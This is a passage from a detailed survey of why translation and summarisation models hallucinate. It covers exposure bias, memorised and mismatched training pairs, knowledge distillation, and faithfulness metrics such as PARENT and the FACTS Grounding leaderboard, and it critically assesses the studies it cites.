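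They then gave the models the correct prefix at every step, so that earlier mistakes could not affect later words. This helped the half written second more than the half written first, in both directions and for all three language pairs. In left-to-right translation from English to Chinese, for example, the second half gained 2.64 points and the first gained 1.70. Errors therefore accumulate to some extent, but this cannot explain why the left half remained better even with correct prefixes.

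Wu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to grammar. English tends to put the main subject first and the modifiers after it, and the opening of a sentence follows more predictable patterns. Japanese puts modifiers first, and in translations into Japanese the right half of the sentence scored higher whether the model wrote from left to right or from right to left.

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) goes further and suggests that exposure bias may be an overestimated problem. In its experiments, a language model trained on Wikipedia continued passages written by people and passages it had written itself. If the model's own mistakes made its later text worse, its continuations of the human passages should have been much better. They were only about 1% better on automatic scores, and the gap did not grow as the passages lengthened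 from 20 to 60 words. Human raters gave similar results, scoring the quality of continuations after 20 words at 3.74 for human passages and 3.72 for the model's own, on a scale from 0 to 5.

The model could even recover from deliberate damage. He et al. shuffled the words of an Australian air officer's biography into nonsense, and the model continued with a readable passage about who replaced him in October 1942. Shuffling lowered BLEU by roughly 6% to 10%, but the loss shrank as the model wrote more text of its own, which they call self-recovery.

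However, the model recovered only well-formed English. It had a short prompt to set the topic but no source that determined what each sentence should say. Judged by fluency alone, "Do not drive or use machines" is also a successful recovery. In translation, a model that recovers fluency but not the meaning of the source produces a convincing hallucination.

The results of Wu and colleagues are also compatible with those of Wang and Sennrich, because Wu and colleagues averaged over ordinary test sets, where detached output is probably too rare to affect BLEU much. Wang and Sennrich, too, found little benefit from minimum risk training on familiar text, and they conclude that the importance of exposure bias varies greatly between datasets. It matters less when the model rarely makes a wrong start.

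### A weak grasp of the source

In *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022) place the fault earlier, in how the model represents the source. They had an English–German Transformer, trained mainly on news, translate 7,883 sentences from TED talks. They counted 652 outputs as hallucinations because these shared almost no words with the reference. They then froze the model and trained a simple classifier to predict each word of the reference from the internal representations at each layer.

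When the classifier used the encoder's initial word representations, before any context was processed, it was right 39.0% of the time over the whole test set but only 28.6% on the hallucinated sentences. After all six encoder layers, its accuracy was 43.4% and 31.5%, so most of the gap already existed before the encoder processed context. In the decoder's last layer, accuracy was 68.0% for the whole set and 55.3% for the hallucinated sentences, and the gap almost disappeared when the researchers removed cross-attention from that layer. Yan and colleagues conclude that weak word representations and vulnerable cross-attention are associated with hallucination, and that the mechanism that processes the target prefix is not at fault.

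The last step is doubtful. Without cross-attention, accuracy in that layer fell to about 5% for both groups, which left little room for a gap between them. Removing the mechanism that reads the prefix also halved the gap in the same layer, though not in the one below. More importantly, the decoder received the correct prefix throughout the test, so the experiment cannot show how the model behaves after a wrong one. The results are relevant to why an output goes wrong at the start. A model with a poor representation of an unfamiliar sentence is more likely to choose the wrong opening, and exposure bias could then explain why it continues to go wrong.

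### Errors that feed on themselves in language models

Modern language models learn from far more text than these translation systems, but they still tend to repeat their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports an experiment on long tasks that varied how many of a model's earlier answers were wrong and measured its accuracy on the hundredth turn. Accuracy fell as the number of earlier errors rose, even in larger models. However, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering remained about as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

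*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found a related pattern in factual claims. In long answers from Qwen3 models, an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio grew from 1.08 in the smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 1.71 in one with 8 billion. The model's uncertainty rose at the first false claim but halved within one token, while its disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. A detector that relies on the model's own confidence could therefore miss the later errors in a chain.

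Whether bigger models are less reliable, as the paper's title suggests, depends on the measure. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% to 29% as the models grew. Multiplying these figures by the two ratios gives about 80% and 50% for the chance of an unsupported claim after another unsupported one, so the larger model was still less likely to make a second error. Chakrabarti checked claims against facts, not a source, and some of the clustering of errors may reflect topics that the model knew badly.

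Language models can sometimes correct errors in their own reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted errors in the models' reasoning. Every model recovered in some cases, occasionally with a remark such as "Wait a minute, let me double-check that". The errors still reduced success rates by an average of 78.1% for models under 30 billion parameters and 41.7% for larger ones. These averages exclude the reasoning model R1, which had no meaningful drop.

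These experiments used reasoning and factual tasks, so they don't show how often a language model returns to the source in the middle of a translation. They do suggest that a model could return if it reasons before writing the final text, because it can abandon a bad opening before the reader sees it. A translator that writes only the final text has nowhere to write "Wait a minute" and start over, because every word it writes stays in the output.

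## What in the training data teaches a model to ignore its input?

Training models on their own translations removed only about a fifth of the hallucinations that Wang and Sennrich counted, so exposure bias cannot be the whole cause. The training data may also contribute. One German–English collection of about 160,000 sentence pairs from TED talks matches the German for "and we had no idea where he was" with "it looks like the technological problem is solved". Standard training treats this like any other pair, but the German doesn't help predict the English. The model can lower the loss only by memorising the pair or by learning to write plausible English regardless of the German.

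Raunak and colleagues list this pair among their examples. They used the collection for their main experiments on how training data causes hallucination, which studied sentences that a model memorises and pairs whose two halves do not match.

### Memorised sentences

To measure memorisation, they trained ten small Transformers, each on a random selection of about 101,000 pairs, so that a typical pair was in the training data of some models but not others. They then compared the two groups of models:

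memorisation value = average score of models trained with the pair − average score of models trained without it

The score is the chrF similarity between a model's translation and the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. If models trained with a pair average 0.95 on it and models trained without it average 0.25, its memorisation value is 0.70, so most of the score comes from having seen that exact pair. The mismatched pair about the technological problem has a value of 0.08, which suggests that a model of this size does not memorise an isolated bad pair.

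The most memorised pairs are often correct but odd. For example, the German *mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam* is paired with "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble" and has a memorisation value of 0.94. Nothing else in the data would lead a model to "gobble", so it has to memorise this pair. Memorisation is not a fault in itself. Raunak and colleagues draw on Vitaly Feldman's theory that a model may need to memorise rare examples to do well on similar ones.

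The researchers took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random others, and added each of 30 common words in turn to the start of the German. At least one word caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences but in only one of the random sentences. Most insertions caused no hallucination even in the memorised sentences, which produced 431 hallucinations from up to 3,000 insertions. Measuring memorisation with BLEU instead gave counts of 42 and 2. Counting only exact reproductions of the whole reference narrowed the gap to 8 against 4, perhaps because this cruder score is worse at identifying memorised pairs.

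A plausible explanation is that the model associates the memorised translation with one exact source. If an extra word breaks the association, the model has no general knowledge of *mjam* to fall back on. But the comparison does not fully separate the effect of memorisation from the effect of unusual sentences. Several of the memorised examples are short and repetitive, and one extra word changes a four-word sentence more than a twenty-word one. Raunak and colleagues noticed that the memorised sentences looked different from the rest but did not measure the difference. A control group of unmemorised sentences that were equally short and unusual would have made the result more convincing.

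### Four kinds of mismatched pair

The other experiment concerns hallucinations on unaltered sentences. Raunak and colleagues trained four models on the TED data, each with 21,000 mismatched pairs added, about 12% of the new total. The pattern of mismatch was different for each model. The added sentences came from WMT 2014, a larger collection that includes news and parliamentary debates.

| Pattern | Pairs added for German to English | What lowers the training loss |
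|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pairs | 21,000 German sentences, each with a different English sentence | Writing any plausible English |
| Repeated targets | 21 English sentences, each with 1,000 different German sources | Writing one of 21 stock answers |
| Repeated sources | 21 German sentences, each with 1,000 different English targets | Predicting words that are common in English |
| Repeated pairs | 21 mismatched pairs, each included 1,000 times | Memorising 21 wrong answers |

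Repeated targets are especially easy to predict without the source. A model that recognises this kind of text can give each of the 21 stock sentences a probability of 1/21, which leaves only log₂ 21 (about 4.4) bits of uncertainty for the whole sentence. In Bugliarello and colleagues' study, ordinary sentences had 57 bits of uncertainty left even when the model was given the source. After the first word or two of a stock sentence, the model can predict the rest from those words alone.

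Repeated sources give the model no stable answer to learn. If a German sentence has 1,000 unrelated English translations, the model can do little better than predict, at each position, whatever usually comes next in English. A search for the most probable words will then keep choosing common phrases and can easily start repeating them. Raunak and colleagues similarly suggest that repeated targets push the encoder to represent different sources in the same way, while repeated sources make the decoder unstable, but they did not test this.

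They checked the models by hand on 21 sentences of the same kind as the added text. The table also gives BLEU on the ordinary test set of TED talks.

| Pairs added | German–English, of 21 | BLEU | English–German, of 21 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hallucinations | 33.65 | 0 hallucinations | 28.33 |
| Unrelated pairs | 7 hallucinations | 33.75 | 3 hallucinations | 28.61 |
| Repeated targets | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them copies of training text | 33.26 | 2 hallucinations, both copies | 27.93 |
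| Repeated sources | 16 loops | 34.03 | 10 loops | 28.67 |
| Repeated pairs | 21 memorised wrong answers | 33.89 | 21 memorised wrong answers | 28.54 |

One of the German sentences describes an unpleasant situation that the speaker wants to avoid in future. The model trained without added pairs translated it well. The model trained with repeated targets produced "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". The output of the model trained with repeated sources began "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" and continued in the same way.

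With only 21 test sentences, nine hallucinations are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 65%, and the difference between seven and nine could easily be chance. The large contrasts are more reliable, since chance is unlikely to produce 16 loops in one model and none in another, or eight exact copies of training sentences. For unrelated pairs and repeated targets, the test sources were new to the model, so the effect of the bad training data had extended to other input. For repeated sources and repeated pairs, the model had seen each test source 1,000 times with wrong translations, so the test could not show whether the effect extends to new sources.

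BLEU scores on the ordinary test set did not reveal the problem. BLEU fell by only 0.4 points with repeated targets, and the other three altered models scored slightly higher than the unaltered one in both directions. A developer who relied on BLEU might have chosen the model that looped. One reason the scores did not drop further is that the test set consisted of TED talks, while the mismatched pairs came from WMT. When the researchers scored the German–English models on the 21 sentences with correct references, BLEU fell from 20.6 to about 13 for unrelated pairs and repeated targets, and below 1 for the other two patterns.

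The experiment is also harsher than ordinary training because it separates the two kinds of text. All the WMT text in training had wrong translations, so a model could learn to ignore any source of that kind. Web collections usually mix good and bad pairs of the same kind of text. The experiment shows that mismatched pairs can cause hallucinations, but not how many hallucinations they cause in ordinary systems.

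### Are hallucinations copies of training text?

Guerreiro and colleagues compared detached hallucinations with training sentences for a German–English model whose training data had no added noise. Only four of the model's 44 distinct fully detached translations exactly matched a training reference, which suggests that stock answers are not the usual cause. The others contained long fragments that occur frequently in the training text.

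The difference from the earlier experiment is to be expected, because each stock sentence there made up about 0.55% of all the training pairs, far more than a single sentence normally would. Real training data is more likely to contain many slightly different versions of a sentence, and a model that learned from them could produce another version without copying any of them. However, the survey of large multilingual models found exact matches in the training data for toxic sentences that the models repeated, so copying also happens without deliberately added noise.

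However, familiar wording doesn't prove that a mismatched pair caused the error. Many correctly translated hotel reviews could also make "The staff were very friendly and helpful" a likely output, and a source about rooms and windows that the model processes poorly might be enough to trigger it. This explanation is less convincing for the source about mobile phones, which led to the same translation but has nothing to do with hotels.

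Guerreiro and colleagues' training data probably contained many bad pairs. The filter they used rejected about 600,000 of the 1.9 million pairs in the held-out third of the collection. The training pairs were selected at random from the same collection, so the filter would probably have rejected about a third of them too. Many of the rejected pairs may be clumsy or incomplete translations rather than unrelated sentences. Training a second model without the pairs that fail the filter, and counting its hallucinations, would have shown how much those pairs mattered.

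### When a model writes the next model's training data

Developers often use one translation model to create training data for another, and the second model can learn the first one's hallucinations. In back-translation, a model translates ordinary text from the target language into the source language. A German-to-English system would then train on machine-written German paired with human-written English. In sequence-level knowledge distillation, a large teacher model translates the source half of the training data, and a smaller student model learns from those translations.

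Raunak and colleagues used their altered models for both purposes and estimated the number of hallucinations automatically. They counted a translation if it was among the 1% least similar in meaning to their sources and either repeated a phrase too often or was also the translation of a different source. For distillation, the models translated the original TED sentences, without the added pairs. By this measure, the human translations contained 41 suspect sentences and the unaltered teacher's contained 120. The teacher trained with repeated targets produced 688, while the other three produced between 119 and 136.

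For back-translation, the models translated a million English sentences into German. The model trained with repeated targets produced 7,280 suspect translations and the one trained with unrelated pairs 5,009, compared with 12 for repeated pairs and 3 for repeated sources. The count for repeated targets may be much too low, because the method considers only the 10,000 least similar translations. Without that limit, 176,184 of this model's translations were identical to its translation of some other sentence. The models trained with repeated pairs and repeated sources each had fewer than 70 such translations, so almost all of the 176,184 were probably due to the added pairs.

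The two methods would pass on this error in different forms. In distillation, a stock answer becomes the target for many different sources, so the student is trained on the same pattern that damaged its teacher. In back-translation, the machine-written sentence becomes the source, so the next model would be trained on one German sentence with many unrelated English translations, which is the pattern that led to loops. Raunak and colleagues did not train further models to test this.

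Dankers and Raunak (2025) studied distillation in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*. They used ordinary WMT data without added noise, with 12 to 48 million pairs in each of five translation directions. They compared each student model with a baseline of the same size trained on the human translations. The students translated better on average. For English to German, the student's BLEU score was 32.5, against 30.2 for the baseline.

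But the students also produced 31% more loops on average, and 13.8% more translations that they repeated for at least five sources. Loops remained rare, and they did not increase for Polish to English. In English to German, they rose from about 14 to 21 in every 100,000 translations. On separate web text, the students looped more than the baselines in only three of the five directions. The measure of repeated translations is imprecise, since a similar rule in Guerreiro and colleagues' study flagged mostly acceptable translations and ordinary errors.

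Dankers and Raunak found a clearer increase in memorisation, using the shortened-source test that had exposed the Peru example. The rate was 57% higher in the students, although they had seen only the roughly 18% of human translations that their teachers reproduced. Students also memorised new material from the teachers. One learned to add the name of a website, AmarillasLatinas.net, to a phrase about the electrical industry even when the shortened source no longer mentioned the site.

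Distillation nevertheless repaired some of the worst training data. In one mismatched pair, the French was about a cheese from the Hamel shop, while the German was about an expensive cheese made from donkey's milk. The teacher did not reproduce the wrong German, and the student's translation was closer to the French than either the teacher's or the baseline's. Perhaps a teacher filters out isolated mismatches because it cannot predict them, but passes on its own errors because it makes them consistently. This would explain how students can be better on average and still fail badly more often.

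### Removing the mismatched pairs

A filter that compares the meanings of the two halves of each pair should in principle catch all four patterns. Removing every pair with a repeated target would discard too much. In the original TED data, 1,900 English sentences appeared with more than one German source, but only 41 of these were suspicious by Raunak and colleagues' measure. They also suggest training methods that give less weight to pairs with an unusually high loss. These methods may discard rare but correct pairs, since "gobble" is also hard to predict from *mjam*. The choice of filter matters too, because some quality-estimation models, such as COMET-QE, are poor at recognising fully detached translations.

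Dankers and Raunak tested the effect of cleaner data by briefly training the teacher further on 500,000 pairs whose human translations it could almost reproduce and for which its confidence was high. Loops fell by 55% in the teachers and 59% in their students, while BLEU hardly changed. Further training on random pairs did not reduce loops. This suggests that the choice of data matters, although the selected pairs may also have been easier in other ways. Loops also fell when the teacher generated the student's training data with a wider beam.

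### Does this apply to language models?

No comparable experiment has varied the mismatched pairs in a large language model's training data and counted the model's hallucinations. Recent studies of noisy translation data mostly report BLEU, which did not reflect the damage in the small models.

Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, trained a language model with 1.1 billion parameters on web text followed by translation pairs. In one version, they first used a quality-estimation model to remove about a quarter of the Chinese–English pairs and 71% of the Indonesian–English ones. When the prompt contained five example translations, filtering slightly lowered BLEU in all four translation directions. Without examples, filtering made little difference except from English to Chinese, where BLEU rose from 9.6 to 24.2. They conclude that language models are quite resilient to noisy data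 at this scale, but they ran each experiment only once and did not count hallucinations.

In the training data for another of their models, each Chinese or Indonesian sentence was followed by a random English one. This model scored 14.7 BLEU from Indonesian to English, compared with 27.5 for a model trained on the same sentences correctly paired and 5.9 for one trained on the Indonesian sentences without their English translations. Mismatched pairs therefore did not stop the model from learning some translation, perhaps because the right English sentences were elsewhere in the data.

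*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a closer test, in which the researchers replaced up to 40% of the French references for English sentences with unrelated ones. At 40%, Llama 2 7B's BLEU score fell only from 52.0 to 50.4, and the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B's fell from 44.8 to 42.7. GPT-2, which could barely translate to begin with, fell from 5.1 to 1.8. Llama lost about 3% of its score, which could mean that all its translations became slightly worse or that roughly one in 33 became useless.

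The pattern of noise may explain why the larger models performed so well despite it. Suppose the best opening word has a probability of 0.5 among good translations. If 40% of the references are random, its probability falls to about 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, but the random references begin in so many ways that no other word is as probable. Greedy search, which the researchers used, still chooses the right opening. If all the wrong references were the same sentence, its first word would have a probability of about 0.4, and greedy search would choose it instead. The study did not include repeated targets, the pattern that led the smaller translation models to produce stock answers.

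Correct training data can also teach a language model to neglect its input. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long text and asked eight open models to retrieve it. Most did worse after they had been trained to follow instructions. They linked the problem to the markers that label text as coming from the user or the assistant. Llama 2 13B recovered 92.1% of the key words with the markers and 95.8% without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that training examples the models could answer from memory taught them to rely less on text supplied by the user.

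In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that reliance on the input first rose and then fell during this kind of training. In a workshop version of the paper, they attribute the fall to examples in which the input only repeats what the model already knows. The input in these examples fully supports the answer, unlike in a mismatched pair, but in both cases the model can lower its loss without using the input. This should matter less in translation, where a model can rarely guess the whole output without the source.

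Language models now write much of the translation data that developers use for training. *TransClean* cites work by de Gibert and colleagues in which noisy translations from GPT-4o still improved systems for several languages with little data. Machine-written examples can even reduce hallucination if they show a model which outputs to avoid. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* reports that training on a model's hallucinations paired with better translations reduced hallucination by 96%.

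Errors in the training data can reappear in the output. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) describes models trained on sentences generated with the help of grammar books. Some of the training pairs for Mandan, a Native American language, contained grammatical labels, and one of these labels appeared in an English translation. The best model for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, repeated prominent words or added unrelated content when the input contained unknown words. A lack of data could also explain the Kalamang errors.

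Some developers check for such problems before training. *Enhancing Document-Level Machine Translation via Filtered Synthetic Corpora and Two-Stage LLM Adaptation* (2026) describes using BLEU, COMET and LaBSE to filter English–German translations written by Llama 3.1 8B. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) provides a much larger set of machine translations, made from educational web pages in 36 languages, using compact encoder-decoder models to save computation. The first tests of models trained on these translations were encouraging, but the HPLT developers call for more thorough studies of the risks before such text is used to train large language models.

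## Does the same thing happen when the input is a document or a table?

Some good tests for translation don't work for summaries, because a translation should convey everything in its source, while a summary should leave most of it out. When a source word contributes nothing to a translation, the model has probably omitted it, but a word that contributes nothing to a summary may have been unimportant. Dale and colleagues checked translations by asking whether the source and the translation each followed from the other. An article never follows from a one-sentence summary of it, so a summary can only be checked for whether the document supports it.

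The failures look different too. Summaries unrelated to their documents seem to be rare. More often, a summary is about the right event but contains a phrase that the document doesn't support.

### 500 news articles

Maynez and colleagues measured how often this happened in the systems of 2020. They used 500 BBC articles from XSum, a dataset that pairs each article with a one-sentence summary. Three trained annotators read summaries from four systems and the journalists' own summaries alongside the articles, and marked every passage that the article did not support. The table shows the share of summaries with at least one word that all three annotators marked, divided into intrinsic hallucinations (which misrepresent the article) and extrinsic ones (which add to it).

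| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer trained only on XSum | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer pretrained on other text | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The systems added outside material no more often than the journalists did, but they misrepresented the article more than twice as often. Most of the systems' additions were false, while the journalists' were presumably true. An annotator typically marked one or two passages per summary, averaging six to eight words each.

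ROUGE, the usual automatic score for summaries, counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a reference, and it was a poor indicator of these errors. One summary of the article about Zac Goldsmith's nomination called him "Nigel" and said he led UKIP and had already been elected mayor. Its ROUGE score for single words was 45.7, while a summary with no errors scored 66.7 and another bad one 35.3. Across all the summaries, the single-word score had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness. A classifier's estimate of the probability that the article entails the summary had a higher correlation, 0.43, but this is still only moderate.

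### References that say more than their source

The journalists' figures suggest a cause. An XSum reference is the sentence that introduced the article, and writers often put facts there that they don't repeat below, such as the year 2016 in the Goldsmith example. During training, a model is penalized for giving "2016" a low probability, even though the year can't be inferred from the article. It can reduce the penalty by learning that a year often appears at this point and guessing a likely one.

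Most of an XSum reference follows from the source, unlike the target in a mismatched translation pair, so a model still learns to use its input. It also learns from the unsupported parts to add a name, a date or a political party where a journalist would have added one. This would explain why the output stays on topic but gets individual phrases wrong.

The references can't be the whole explanation. The two Transformers learned from the same XSum pairs, but 26.9% of the pretrained one's summaries were faithful, compared with 20.7% for the other. Imitating journalists also wouldn't explain the high rate of intrinsic errors. Maynez and colleagues did not retrain a model on references without the extra facts, which would have directly measured the effect of those facts.

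Datasets that pair tables with text have the same problem. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) examined WikiBio, which pairs the fact boxes of Wikipedia biographies with a sentence about the person. They found that 62% of the sentences contained information missing from the box. The figure is rough because the three raters often disagreed about what a reader could reasonably infer.

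*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) introduced a harder collection, RotoWire, with about 4,900 reports of basketball games. The reports average 337 words, and each comes with a table of about 628 statistics. One report includes the fact that Miami led only once, in the first five minutes, which nobody could learn from final totals. According to *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (Wang, 2020), only about 60% of the content of these reports can be traced to the tables.

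Wiseman and colleagues checked generated reports with a program trained to extract facts from text. From a sentence about the score, it might extract "Miami Heat" and "95", classify the number as points, and look for that entry in the table. For neural systems using a beam of five, between 47% and 71% of the extracted facts matched the table. A simple program that filled numbers into fixed sentences reached 99%. The BLEU ranking was the reverse, with 14.5 for the best neural system and 6.9 for the fixed sentences, because the neural text sounded more like a sports reporter's writing.

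The exact percentages are uncertain. *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018) describes a bug in the original dataset, since corrected, and another in the code that computed the scores. The method looks for names paired with numbers, so it will probably miss errors such as a wrong location. For example, one neural report opened with the Houston Rockets' defeat in Salt Lake City but later said that they had won "in front of their home crowd".

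### Scoring a text against a table

If the reference contains facts that the table lacks, a score based on the reference alone can favour the wrong output. Dhingra and colleagues designed a score called PARENT, which also uses the table. Here is a shortened version of one of their examples:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | Michael Dahlquist |
| Born | Seattle |
| Occupation | drummer |

Suppose the reference is "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer in Silkworm". One system writes "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer in Genesis", which is false, and another writes "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer from Seattle", which the table supports. The false sentence shares six of its seven words with the reference, while the supported one shares only five.

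PARENT first calculates precision, the share of the output that is correct. A word earns full credit if it is in the reference or the table. "Seattle" now counts and "Genesis" doesn't, so both sentences score 6/7. (The second loses a point for "from", which is in neither.)

It then calculates recall, the share of the relevant information that the output includes, in two ways. The first compares the output with the reference, counting only the words that the table supports, which here are "Michael", "Dahlquist" and "drummer". Both systems score 3/3, with no penalty for leaving out "Silkworm". The second compares the output with the table. The false sentence covers two of the three rows, and the supported one covers all three.

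The two recalls are combined in a weighted geometric mean. Without human ratings to set the weights, the weight on the reference is the share of the table that the reference itself covers, in this case 2/3:

recall = (recall against reference)^(2/3) × (recall against table)^(1/3)

This gives 0.87 for the false sentence and 1 for the supported one. Combining recall with precision as in F1 gives final scores of 0.87 and 0.92, so the supported sentence scores higher. The full version does the same with sequences of up to four words.

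Dhingra and colleagues compared the scores with 8,800 human choices between pairs of texts from 16 systems. The average correlation with people's ranking of the systems was 0.84 for the word-matching version of PARENT, 0.48 for BLEU and −0.03 for ROUGE. Among 13 settings of the same model, ROUGE had a correlation of −0.59, so a developer who used it to choose a setting would have tended to pick a worse one. PARENT was much weaker on single pairs of texts, where it agreed with people only about 60% of the time.

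Checking whether a sentence's words appear in the table doesn't show whether the sentence uses them correctly. Dahlquist was born in Seattle and died in Illinois, but a sentence saying that he died in Seattle would still get credit for "Seattle". An accurate paraphrase would lose credit for any words that aren't in the table.

### Checking a text against a document

A document has no rows to look up, so researchers use models that compare meanings. In the entailment method, a program splits the output into sentences and gives each one to a classifier along with the document. The classifier estimates the probabilities that the document entails the sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. The program can then average the entailment probabilities or report the lowest. XSum summaries are single sentences, so Maynez and colleagues needed only one comparison per summary.

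Their classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences, not whole articles, and it overestimated faithfulness. It labeled 42% of the pretrained Transformer's summaries as entailed by the article, while the annotators found only 27% faithful. Even with a better classifier, a system could get a perfect score by copying the first sentence of any document. Maynez and colleagues therefore recommend using entailment together with a reference-based score.

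In a second method, one model writes questions that the summary answers, another answers them from the document, and a program compares the two sets of answers. If the summary says that Leeds beat Huddersfield, the question might be "Who did Leeds beat?", and an error would show up if the answer based on the document were different.

In the same study, this method had a correlation of only 0.04 with faithfulness. In one summary, a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer from both texts was "coal", so the summary passed even though annotators had marked it as hallucinated. The system also wrote fewer than two questions per summary on average, which left many claims untested. Later systems may well write better questions, but an invented detail can always appear in the wording of a question about something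 else, where it goes unchecked.

The third method is to give a language model the document and the output and ask whether the document supports the output. The model can recognize a paraphrase or combine facts from distant paragraphs, but it can also accept a vague answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks what a report gives as the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy. The response says that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges, which the report fully supports but which tells the user almost nothing.

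Judges can also miss errors. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M3*, planted errors in texts in four languages and asked language models to identify the type of error. The models did worse on summaries of conversations than on answers to questions, and worse in Hindi than in English. Labelled examples may help. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) describes a judge that first reads other models' responses to the same article, in which people have marked the hallucinations. It agreed with human labels much more often than did judges given no examples or specially trained classifiers. Vectara uses one such classifier for its public ranking of summarisers, and counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5.

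### How often do newer models stay within the document?

FACTS Grounding, one of the four tests in the leaderboard, measures whether long responses stay within a document of up to 32,000 tokens. The model may be asked for a summary, an answer or a rewrite, and is told not to use outside knowledge. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each decide whether the document supports every claim in the response and whether the response properly addresses the request. A response with even one unsupported claim fails. The table gives the results Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, so it omits models released since. Its last column is from a separate test in which models answer factual questions from memory.

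| Model | Grounding in a document | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

A response passes only if all its claims are supported, so the pass rate can be much lower than the share of claims that are supported. If a response makes 20 claims and each has an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, the chance that it passes is 0.985²⁰, or about 74%.

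The judges are also unreliable. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published percentages imply that people rated 252 as supported and 68 as unsupported. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 33 of the 68 unsupported responses, but also wrongly flagged 42 supported ones. GPT-5 flagged 46 of the 68, but wrongly flagged 69 supported ones. A judge that approved every response would have matched the human ratings 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini and 72% for GPT-5, but it would have flagged none of the unsupported responses.

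On this sample, averaging the two judges' results would give 70% of responses as supported, compared with 79% according to people. The leaderboard's absolute scores could be off by a similar amount, and differences of a few points between models mean little if the judges' mistakes vary with writing style. Two of the companies in the ranking also supplied the judges, and language models tend to favour their own output. Using a judge from each company reduces this bias but may not remove it.

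The choice of judge also affects comparisons over time. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a judge in the first version of the test, caught only about 10 of the 68 unsupported responses when given the original instructions. A model could therefore score lower on the second version without having become less faithful.

More recent results cover smaller models and an easier task. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, gave five open models a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appears in it word for word. For the four larger models, which have 12 to 70 billion parameters, a classifier marked unsupported words in 1% to 3% of the English answers and 18% to 27% of the Icelandic ones. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the figures were 7% in English and 60% in Icelandic.

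Translation systems also hallucinate more in languages with less training data, but part of this gap may come from the detector. Thoresen and Smart trained the detector on errors that GPT-5-mini had planted in correct answers, and they warn that it may raise more false alarms in languages like Icelandic. They did not have people check the flagged answers.

### Notes from a medical consultation

When a model summarizes medical consultations, developers need to count omissions as well as hallucinations, and to consider the harm each error could do. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that classifies the errors in a generated document, compares successive versions of the system that wrote it, and assesses how each error could affect a patient.

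Suppose a model turns a consultation of 200 sentences into a note of 20. The note lists an allergy that nobody mentioned and leaves out four sentences about a medicine the patient takes. One of the note's 20 sentences is hallucinated, so the hallucination rate is 5%. The four omitted sentences are 2% of the 200 spoken, but 20% of those that belonged in the note if there were only 20 of them. This makes the omission rate hard to compare with the hallucination rate, and neither measures how dangerous the error is. The omission could matter more than the invented allergy if a doctor relies on the note and prescribes a drug that interacts with the missing medicine.

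A doctor who was at the consultation can catch an invented allergy by reading the note, but a missing medicine is harder to notice because nothing on the page is wrong.

### When the model already knows an answer

Models with more world knowledge may also depart from a document by adding facts from outside it, which can help when the document leaves out relevant information. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, 6.6% of the pretrained Transformer's summaries contained true extrinsic additions, compared with 2.2% of the recurrent network's.

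The same knowledge becomes a problem when the document contradicts it, as in the Sherlock Holmes example from Liu and colleagues. A model that answers from memory may state a true fact but not answer a user's question about what the passage says.

The FACTS results suggest that recalling more facts doesn't make a model better at staying within a document. Gemini 3 Pro answered many more questions from memory than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored five points lower on grounding. GPT-5 mini answered far fewer from memory than o3 but scored 22 points higher on grounding. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that memory caused the grounding failures.

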